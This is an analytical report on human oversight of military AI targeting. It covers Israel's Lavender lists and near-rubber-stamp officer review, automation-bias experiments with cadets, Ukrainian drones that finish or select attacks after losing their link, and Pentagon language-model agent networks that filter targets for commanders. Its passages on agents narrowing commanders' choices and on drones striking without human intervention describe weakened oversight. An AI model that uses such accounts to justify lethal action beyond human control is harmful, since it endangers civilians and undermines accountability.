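In earlier wars, the Israeli army reserved strikes on private homes for senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence that a man held such a rank, find his address and find out when he was home. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army allowed such strikes on every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. Officers could not investigate tens of thousands of people as they had investigated the commanders.

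The sources said that after the sample showed 90 per cent accuracy, the army asked them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order. They did not have to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the program had chosen somebody. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so he spent 20 seconds on each target checking that the person was a man, usually by listening to a voice.

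This check could catch a mistake only when the marked person was a woman. If 100 of every 1,000 marked people were not militants, and 20 of those 100 were women, the check would remove the 20 women and leave the 80 men. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. In those cases, a male voice on the phone would have passed the check even though the speaker was not the militant.

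Hill and Gerras (2026), of the US Army War College, cite B.'s account as an example of the deference they expect from people who face more decisions than they can handle. That explanation fits his own figures poorly, because he did "dozens" of these checks a day, and even 90 at 20 seconds each would take half an hour. He may have had a lot of other work, but the checks were short mainly because the procedure required nothing more.

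The army as a whole did face a shortage of analysts. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 people would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 days for 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Another officer defended not spending that time. He thought a senior commander was worth an investigation but a junior militant was not, and he accepted that some strikes would hit the wrong people as a result.

B. also defended the program, saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument, because an angry analyst might well have been less than 90 per cent accurate. The army's sample could not show whether this was so, because staff checked only the machine's choices and did not score human analysts on the same people.

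People still made many of the decisions that determined who died. Two sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks. B. said the limit later fell to five and then rose again. One officer, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked targets and sent an alert when they entered their homes. He later thought this was a serious decision to leave to someone of his rank. Each of these decisions covered hundreds or thousands of people the officer knew nothing about. In B.'s account, automation had in effect replaced human judgement about individual targets.

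### The army's denial

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called the software in question a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each target.

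The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by one of the army's own officers. The head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the army had used it in Gaza in May 2021, ranking the results and setting a threshold. He also insisted that people made the final decisions. The machine may have been an earlier program than Lavender, but it made the kind of prediction that the IDF said it did not use.

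The second part is harder to test because it describes directives, and officers in an operations room can skip independent verification even when directives require it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible for this reason. Both describe software that gathers data for an analyst, but they differ over what the analyst does next. They conflict outright on civilian harm, since a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 deaths is incompatible with a separate assessment.

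### What the testimony supports

The officers had first-hand knowledge, and several described their own part in killing civilians, something people rarely invent. They also disagreed about whether the system was justified, so they were not just repeating an agreed complaint. Their accounts are good evidence that some officers approved targets with almost no review.

The six sources can't show how common this was. Four of them gave the figure of 37,000, but only one gave the review time of 20 seconds. Nobody outside the army knows the average review time, how often officers rejected a name or how many strikes began with Lavender. The dates don't fit together well either. One officer, E., said mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Other sources said the army approved the use of automatic lists about two weeks into the war, and one said the tracking lists grew some weeks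 later to include everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, Lavender may have influenced far fewer strikes than the length of its list suggests.

Later publications add less independent confirmation than one might expect from their number. Fortune (2024) noted that the Guardian's reporting drew on accounts that +972 had shared with it. The 2026 documentary *Naza*, in which soldiers describe the army's methods, is by Abraham and Rachel Szor. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. Human Rights Watch (2024) did its own analysis and found that four digital tools used by Israeli forces in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That finding doesn't show how carefully officers checked the tools' output.

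Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the best-known claim from early reports on Lavender, that officers had only seconds to decide, was probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, they attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. The two explanations can be reconciled, because if a commander decides that 90 per cent is good enough, an officer has no official reason to spend more than 20 seconds checking for errors.

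Former intelligence staff have since told the newspaper Haaretz about targets that people picked by hand. According to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, which summarises the report, reservists with no intelligence training in the Targeting Directorate looked for minor figures and marked people who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. In another case, intelligence staff knew that a Hamas commander was in a tunnel under one of several large buildings in the Jabalia refugee camp, but not which one. The request to bomb them all went to the chief of staff with an estimate that about 100 people would be killed or wounded, and the air force carried out the strike. One veteran later put the deaths at around 250. Senior people had considered that strike individually, so closer human attention would not by itself have made the bombing more restrained.

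Approval can also serve a purpose other than control. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On this account, each 20-second check would have added another such decision to the record.

### Cadets, civilians and pictures of aircraft

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and her co-authors give the USS Vincennes as an example. In their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

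Their experiment tested both tendencies in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The researchers had invited all 529 students on a compulsory course. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

Each participant saw pictures of aircraft and had to say whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. The answer depended on the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had either ten or seven seconds for each picture and some of the features were partly or fully hidden. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer.

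The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described that source as extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and whether the advice was right or wrong. This made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants heard that the team was out of reach and got no advice.

To measure the two tendencies, Kahn and colleagues used AI advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture:

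| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Cases analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change to the AI's right answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and a gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and performance in practice. In a model restricted to cases where the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

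The 229 cases counted as rejections in the second comparison probably include many cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change, so the comparison probably doesn't show strong algorithm aversion in either group. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easy rounds would produce about 524 cases with advice, close to the 516 in the table. The AI was right in roughly half of them, or 258. If all 229 were true rejections, the cadets would have rejected good advice about nine times out of ten, which is less likely.

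By the same arithmetic, cadets switched to the right answer in about 29 cases, or 11 per cent of the 258, compared with about 10 per cent for the public. Cadets had got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance, so cadets probably needed correcting less often. They may therefore have accepted good advice more readily when they needed it. The published counts can't confirm this, but they show no sign that West Point had replaced automation bias with undue distrust of automation.

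Military training may not have caused the cadets' better result, because people were not assigned to West Point at random. More of the cadets were men, more had studied science or engineering, and all took part three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common. They also knew more about AI and trusted its accuracy less. Training is a reasonable explanation, since the academy teaches cadets to work with AI, but selection could have produced some or all of the gap. The result also may not apply to officers with ten years of habits.

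Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues read this as well-calibrated trust, but it could also be a weakness, because the cadets were responding to a reputation and the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the rest. Lavender's officers also had a reputation to go on, the 90 per cent accuracy figure from the sample, which would have become less reliable each time the army lowered the threshold.

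### Earlier experiments

The comparison group came from a larger experiment that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. They gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples included only city dwellers. In the full sample, people were more likely to change their answer on an AI's advice than on a human analyst's, and more likely still if told that the adviser was well tested.

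Automation bias in the 2024 results followed a Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. If this pattern holds, a short introduction to AI could make an officer more likely to defer to it, and only deeper knowledge would bring caution. That would be awkward for armies that plan to train thousands of staff quickly. The later study does not clearly support the idea. Background in AI did not predict automation bias there, but the statistical model could detect only a steady rise or fall, so it would have missed bias that rose with a little knowledge and fell with more.

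Paul Lushenko (2025) studied trust in AI in the US military with a conjoint experiment, in which participants see invented cases that differ in several respects at once so that researchers can estimate how much each respect matters. Kahn and colleagues, summarising this experiment and a related survey of cadets, report that some military groups trust AI in theory but have conservative views about its proper use and oversight. Such answers show what soldiers approve of when they have time to think. An officer could sincerely favour strict oversight in a survey and still approve a name in 20 seconds when his commander is shouting for more targets, as B. said commanders did.

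### Ten seconds with a picture, twenty with a voice

Unlike the experiments, the testimony has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many wrongly marked people the same Israeli officers would have approved if a human colleague had proposed them. But the experiments reproduced almost none of the other conditions in Gaza. Nobody died because of a wrong answer, no commander demanded more aircraft, and the median session lasted 12 minutes, too short to produce the boredom that Patriot crews faced.

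Participants in the experiments also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas Lavender's officers started from the machine's answer. People who have already answered "enemy" have some pride in that answer, so the experiments probably understate how far people defer when the machine answers first. The experiments measured only the mistake of following bad advice, so they could not detect the mistake of doing nothing because the machine raised no alarm, as some American staff reportedly did before the strike on Minab.

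*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. The same caution applies to experiments. A cadet had ten seconds or less, half of B.'s time, but the picture contained the answer. B. had a voice recording that could not show whether the speaker was a militant, so ten minutes with it would have changed very little.

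### Ways to strengthen review

The West Point evidence most directly supports better training as a remedy, but training works only if officers are allowed to act on what they learned. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures can instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and they hold senior leaders responsible for this. According to the sources, this happened with Lavender, where an officer trained to be sceptical would have had the same instructions and the same recording as B.

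A minimum review time would at least limit volume. At ten minutes per target, one officer could approve at most 48 in an eight-hour shift, and a command that wanted more would need more officers. The minimum would not make officers think about each target, because they could wait ten minutes and then approve it. It would do more if they also had to open the raw intelligence and record a reason for agreeing.

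Evidence from outside the military supports that addition. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Explaining the machine's choice is less dependable, because explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For Lavender, independent verification might have meant confirming from a second source who was carrying the phone that week.

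Commands could also mix in test files whose answers are known to be wrong. The file of a confirmed civil defence worker, for example, would show whether an officer checks anything besides the target's sex. Software would have to remove the file before it reached a pilot. A review of earlier experiments by Lyell and Coiera (2016) offers some indirect support for the idea. It found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Planted errors might keep reviewers alert in the same way, though the review did not test that.

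Many such tests are needed, because an officer who catches all of 20 planted errors could still be missing one real error in seven, at the 95 per cent confidence level. To show that he misses fewer than one in twenty, he would have to catch 59 in a row. At Lavender's reported error rate, an officer who checked 60 names a day would already have had about six real errors among them, but nobody told him afterwards which ones they were.

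## Ukraine: drones that choose targets when the link is lost

The Israeli officers who approved Lavender's names could have refused them, because nothing happened until an officer acted. A drone pilot in Ukraine can lose that chance mid-attack if jamming cuts the radio link, because the drone then either crashes or continues without the pilot. Ukraine and Russia have both put software on drones that lets them continue. Many of these drones finish an attack on a target that a human chose. Some reportedly choose the target themselves, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

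### Why the link fails close to the target

The most common Ukrainian-built drones are small first-person-view (FPV) models, which send video to a pilot who steers them into the target by radio. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a jammer of the same power, the noise reaches it 400 times as strongly as the pilot's commands. Better aerials and changes of frequency partly offset this, but the link still tends to fail as the drone nears its target.

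Both sides build millions of drones a year, and jamming has caused thousands to crash early, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex recalled a strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. Links also fail without jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies lessons learned for Ukraine's 413th regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives can break the satellite connection of the Hornet, a longer-range drone, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*.

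Some drones that lose contact with their pilots can return home or fly on through the jamming instead of attacking. They work out where they are by comparing the ground below with stored satellite pictures, as IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes. But a one-way attack drone can cost as little as $400, so bringing it home saves little money, and the gun crew it was sent to hit can keep firing. Commanders therefore have a strong reason to let the drone finish the attack, and some reason to let it look for another target if the first has gone.

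### Finishing an attack that a human chose

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon during its final approach. The pilot finds a target on the video and marks it. The software follows that patch of the picture from frame to frame and corrects the drone's course to keep it centred. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. In that time a lorry doing 40 travels 200 metres, so a drone that held its last heading would miss it.

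VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack near the border village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses. Jamming brought down two ordinary drones. A third crew, Lipa and Bober, flew a semi-autonomous model called Bumblebee. Bober confirmed the building by comparing the camera picture with a digital map, and Lipa locked on and flipped a switch to give the drone control. The drone lost all contact as it neared the ground but still hit the outer wall. A second drone filmed the impact, but nobody could tell whether it had hurt any Russians.

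Two people chose and checked that warehouse, so humans made the most important decision, but they could not call off the attack during the drone's last few seconds of flight. A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight, but Lipa could not have stopped the Bumblebee if a civilian had walked out of the door. Artillery crews have always accepted that they cannot stop a shell once it is fired, and a shell usually flies for longer than those few seconds.

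The pilot's choice of target is less secure than it sounds, for two reasons. First, if the target passes behind trees, the software may search for it again, and in a convoy of four similar lorries it can lock on to a different one from the one the pilot chose. Second, recognition software can mark a target before the pilot sees it. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes an enthusiastic description of how you may not even see the target, but the AI detects it from a kilometre away and draws a square around it. A pilot who accepts a square around something he can't make out is acting much like the Israeli officer who approved names without looking at the intelligence.

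### How widely armies use it, and how often it hits

Terminal guidance came into large-scale use on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. Bumblebee's maker had recorded more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. Ukrainian units use over 70 AI systems to strike targets, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, according to defence ministry figures in LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026).

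In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold during 2026, but omits the starting number. None of these figures gives the share of attacks that use AI guidance. A tenfold rise from one strike in a thousand would still leave 99 in 100 to human pilots. VTC News wrote that drones under full human control still caused most of the casualties.

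The best-known hit rates come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, whose evidence runs to the end of 2024. It gives a success rate of 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. At the midpoints of those ranges, a hit takes an average of about 6.7 drones without autonomous navigation and 1.3 with it. At $400 per drone, each hit without it would cost about $2,700. Adding a $75 guidance module to each drone, the midpoint of one Ukrainian maker's price range, would reduce that to about $630.

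CSIS drew these rates from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The manufacturers sell the modules and the officers want more of them, so both have an interest in a high figure. The interviews also could not control for other differences. Crews may have saved the expensive drones for clearer targets, or counted hits differently. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point of the target. Jamming brings down so many ordinary drones that an improvement this large is unlikely to be imaginary, but nobody has published a trial that measures it.

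The ministry came closest in September 2026, when it tested guidance modules from seven companies under one set of rules. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed, which required two hits in three attempts. If every module hit 75 per cent of the time, about six would be expected to pass, which fits the rates in the CSIS interviews. But if every module hit only 60 per cent of the time, there would still be nearly a one-in-four chance of six or more passing. The ministry's account mentions no jamming, no other vehicles that could confuse the software and no human pilots for comparison. The ministry wants to spread the technology as widely as possible.

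### Picking the target as well

A drone selects its own target when a human sets only the limits of the attack, such as an area and a type of object. CSIS found no system in Ukraine that located, selected and engaged a target entirely by itself. Several later reports claim this has changed.

The Hornet is the most important Ukrainian case because the army uses it in large numbers. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Zhluktenko, however, used the Hornet as his example of target lock, in which a human picks the target first. Both descriptions could be right if the drone has two modes. Modern Ghana's *Ukraine* cautions that it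 is very difficult to know exactly what the AI does. Footage of a burning lorry doesn't show whether a human or the AI chose it as the target.

An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thought the operator would still be needed in the medium term. He described an operator who guides the drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target independently. The word "operator" can therefore hide a change, because the software now decides to hit a particular vehicle. He also warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

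The most closely examined case is a Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a small drone came down beside a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officers and drone specialists told The New York Times that operators had sent the drone to that station and that its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, chose the exact target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it hit a neighbouring building instead.

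Much of the evidence comes from similar drones that failed to explode in earlier attacks. They had small Nvidia computers and no aerials for remote control. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI* points out that a drone without aerials may simply be following a programmed route, so their absence alone proves little. Stronger evidence comes from the drones' unencrypted files, in which specialists found terrain images and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of its kind, if the findings hold. The specialists were on the side under attack, although Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from photographs.

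Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) overstates how much the software decided. According to the Ukrainian account, people chose a civilian petrol station as the target, and the program selected a tank within it. Closer human control in the last seconds might have saved the three people who died, but the station would still have been a civilian target.

Other claims are weaker still. A Ukrainian manufacturer said that ten quadcopters ordered to destroy everything they encountered had killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a single test about two years earlier, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The company has a product to promote, and the journal adds "if true". Three days before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian specialist known as Flash said Russia was already using autonomous Molniya drones there in large numbers, according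 to Костенко's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (2026). The analyst Rob Lee also describes Russian use of AI-equipped Molniyas, but says that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*. These reports make it likely that some drones have selected targets, but they don't show how many did or how often the software was wrong.

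Interceptors that chase other drones are a separate case because, as with Patriot, there is little time to act and usually nobody aboard the target. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says that Ukraine designed its Octopus interceptor to attack without a human approving each interception. More commonly, an operator still locks on to the target first, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*.

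### Delta, the connected counterpart

Delta is the Ukrainian defence ministry's system for sharing a live picture of the battlefield. Military authorities increasingly require makers of drones and other sensors to feed data from their products into Delta or similar platforms, so that one unit can see what another unit's drone has found. Microphone stations called Zvook recognise drones by their sound from up to 4.8 kilometres away and report to Delta within 12 seconds, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. A program named Griselda adds intelligence from intercepted Russian messages and group chats.

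Avengers, an AI platform inside Delta, searches drone and camera video for Russian equipment and can identify up to 12,000 items a week. According to The Cipher Brief, people then confirm the targets, decide which ones to use scarce munitions on and control escalation. Ukrainian officials describe Avengers as a filter for human judgement. In the American experiments' terms, Delta helps to form kill chains, but people still put together the part that ends in an attack.

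The Cipher Brief doubts that people can check so many proposals properly. Spending five minutes on each of the 12,000 proposals a week would take 25 analysts working full time. An army could find that many, so the total alone doesn't prove that approval has become a formality. Whether it has depends on how many people share the work and how many of the proposals are repeat sightings of the same vehicle, and the article gives neither number.

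### Too few operators

Ukrainian officials and units cite three pressures to make drones more autonomous. First, Russia hunts drone operators, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its own in a week. Second, the army is short of soldiers. When Mykhailo Fedorov became defence minister, he disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave, and front-line units work at 50 to 60 per cent of authorised strength. Third, there are more targets than people can review.

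Each of these pressures has a different remedy. Terminal guidance helps an army short of soldiers because a recruit can learn to use it in half an hour to a day, but each attack still needs a pilot. To protect operators, Fedorov wanted them to control drones from anywhere in the country, which requires more communication. Only the shortage of people to watch video and pick targets is a direct reason to let software pick them, since one operator could then run many drones. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that such incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

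If the Hornet's satellite connection usually lasts until the dive, a human could choose the target before then. Jamming is therefore a better reason to automate guidance during the dive than to automate target selection. A stronger reason to let software choose targets is that a military could send hundreds of Hornets at once without hundreds of pilots.

### Autonomy without the web

A kill web depends on communications. An essay on the academic blog Duck of Minerva argued that where an enemy blocks communications, armed forces have an incentive to combine sensor and shooter in one platform and give it permission to fire. A drone that searches for its own target is such a platform. Like a tank, it carries a whole kill chain, but it has no crew.

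The practical case for letting a drone choose its own targets is strongest when it has lost its link, which is also when it has the least information. Suppose a drone crosses into a jammed area at ten o'clock with orders to attack armoured vehicles. Five minutes later, Delta shows Ukrainian vehicles entering the same area, and the commander cancels the attack. The drone receives neither the new positions nor the order. No second sensor can check what its camera has found, and nobody learns the result unless another drone is watching, as one was at Borysivka. A kill web that has lost some parts can use others, but a drone that has lost contact has only its own camera and old instructions.

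### Keeping the human connected

Armies can also respond to jamming by protecting the link. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable behind it that carries video and commands. Radio jamming can't affect the cable, which gives off no radio signal for the enemy to trace. Ukraine has tested such drones at ranges of more than 20 kilometres, according to 112.ua. The pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away until the last moment.

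Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, expected cables to become more common. His unit had tried AI targeting and found it "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*. The makers of one widely used guidance module, however, say it can follow targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. The two accounts may describe different conditions, since a car on a flat road is easier to track than one that bounces behind bushes.

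Cables can snag or break, and a 20-kilometre cable is too short for a Hornet attacking a road 160 kilometres away. The crew also has to launch from within the cable's length of the target, where Russian drones can search for them. Fibre weakens the argument that jamming forces an army to automate short-range attacks, but it does less to weaken that argument for long-range attacks or to relieve the shortage of pilots.

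Ukraine has also kept soldiers out of some fights while leaving the decisions to people. In December 2024 operators remotely steered dozens of ground robots and FPV drones in an attack on Russian positions near Lyptsi, with no infantry. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots alone had captured a Russian position and that the defenders had surrendered. A person watching through a robot's camera can see soldiers put up their hands. Some Ukrainian targeting software can already single out enemy soldiers, according to a New York Times report reposted by JL (2026), but that does not mean it can tell when a soldier has stopped fighting.

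## Language-model agents in battle management

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that uses other software to pursue a goal over several steps. Agents could take over decisions near the start of the kill chain, where staffs work out what is happening and what deserves attention, whereas a drone that picks its own target takes over a decision near the end. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of agents for battle management and targeting. Little is public about the network's use, so the case against it rests mainly on how agents work rather than on what they have done in war.

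### From questions to goals

FIRESTORM had a task that the Army fixed in advance, which was to identify the weapon that should attack a given target. A language-model agent instead starts from a goal. A commander might type, "Find any launcher that could hit the port before dawn." The language model breaks this into steps and calls another program for the first one, perhaps to search last night's satellite pictures. It reads the result, chooses the next step and repeats the cycle until it judges that it has met the goal. It might send a drone back to look at a wood, compare the pictures with an intercepted radio message and run a matching program to find a battery within range. Then it writes the commander a summary.

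A language-model agent makes some choices that staff used to make. It decides whether launchers that "could hit the port" include only those already within range or also those that could drive into range by four in the morning. It also decides whether to re-examine a blurred shape and when to stop searching. The commander may never learn that there were such choices to make.

An agent can also begin work without a new request. If it has a standing instruction to watch for threats to the port, incoming data can trigger a search at any hour. When several agents work together, each builds on what the last one wrote. The first might report a "possible launcher, partly hidden by trees", the second might shorten this to "launcher", and the third might then look for a weapon to strike it. A human who reads the result would not see that the identification was uncertain.

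Vishal Sikka, a former head of the technology company Infosys, has argued that some tasks are too complex for language models to do reliably. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) explains that a model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, the small piece of text it reads or writes. An agent can partly avoid this limit by handing a hard calculation, such as pairing forty targets with forty weapons, to a program designed for it. But the model still has to describe the problem correctly. If it leaves out that one battery has no shells, even a program that works correctly may assign that battery a target.

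### The Pentagon's Agent Network

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for agents to support battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". On 25 June the Pentagon announced Agent Network. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. The Pentagon's chief AI office leads the project with the regional commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The contractors include Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents.

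The first planned uses of the Department of Defense's agent network are military decision-making and "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. "Predictive targeting" presumably means predicting where a target will be, or what will become one. Units would get their agents through a common network instead of each building its own tools.

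The department said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. The statement clearly rules out autonomous strikes, but "select" is more ambiguous. If agents scan 500 vehicles and show a commander three, the commander selects one of them, but the agents have already ruled out the other 497. On paper, this is still the mildest way for a network to form its own kill chains, as with ACK and FIRESTORM, although the officer may not have asked for a proposal. According to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, military doctrine already describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them.

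The announcement's headline used the word "unleashes", but its text included a promise of testing "throughout development and fielding", and Bloomberg's story treated the fielding as still to come. No public report since then appears to describe a command using Agent Network in operations. When officials listed their successes in September, they talked about Maven, which had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) adds that Cameron Stanley, the chief AI officer, also pointed to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models. Agent Network may be missing from these accounts because it is secret or behind schedule.

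In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that GenAI.mil had already deployed more than 60,000 agents. His examples were agents that search the US legal code and answer questions about the law of armed conflict. He also mentioned an "Agentic Warfighting" effort with European Command, which was still in development. The figure is therefore evidence that agents are common in the Pentagon's offices, but not that they are common in its kill chains.

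Even clerical agents need some supervision. An intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. Checking each of 60,000 agents for ten minutes a day would take 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts. An agent that passes on targeting data might need a daily check, though most reference tools don't.

### Fury and the truck

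In February 2026, Scout AI, a Californian start-up, released a video of AI agents carrying out an entire kill chain. A commander gives one order to the company's software, Fury, and a driverless ground vehicle and several drones find and destroy a truck. This was a company demonstration, not an independent test. Scout AI (2026) says it used real hardware, with no scripted control and nobody operating the vehicles by hand.

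*Automating the Kill Chain*, a commentary on military robotics, gives the order as "find and destroy the red vehicle". Some accounts say the order was spoken, while the company says only that it went through its command interface. A language model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) planned the mission. According to Jacobs in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, it delegated parts of the mission to models about a tenth its size on the ground vehicle and the drones. The ground vehicle drove to a set point and released the drones, and one flew into the truck and detonated its charge. Fury then assessed the damage.

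Fury directs machines from different makers by reading each one's documentation and writing commands in the format it accepts. STITCHES did a similar job with a library of translations. Fury's method could make it quicker to add a new drone, but a misreading of the documentation might not show up until the drone is in the air.

Scout AI says that Fury submitted its plan for approval before acting, while Jacobs writes that the strike took place without real-time human intervention. Both can be right, because in the company's description the commander approved the plan before a drone had identified the truck. Fury then redirected the other machines and ordered the next steps itself. Scout AI describes the human as "in the loop for supervision", which is usually called "on the loop". The commander had approved finding and destroying a type of vehicle, so this was an attack within preset limits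 rather than a proposal.

The video shows that Fury can work, but not how often it does. A system that failed half the time would still have an even chance of producing a good video on the first attempt. Neither the company's release nor Jacobs mentions jamming, failed runs or nearby civilian vehicles. The company expected to need at least another year of development. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft-recognition experiments, told reporters that it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably, since their civilian counterparts sometimes fail at online shopping.

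The Pentagon wants commanders to be able to give orders in plain language. In January its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct many vehicles this way, including the effects, limits and timing they want. Plain language is quick and needs little training, but it is easier to leave something out of a sentence than out of a form. "The red vehicle" is enough when there is one truck in a wood, but on a busy road it could describe several vehicles, and the software has to select one without knowing which the commander meant unless its makers have designed it to request clarification.

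### Davidovic's argument

Jovana Davidovic, who studies the ethics of military AI at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks that for some agents, a human's final approval cannot provide the control that governments say they want. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) focuses on agents used for data fusion (combining reports from many sources into one picture), intelligence analysis and battle management.

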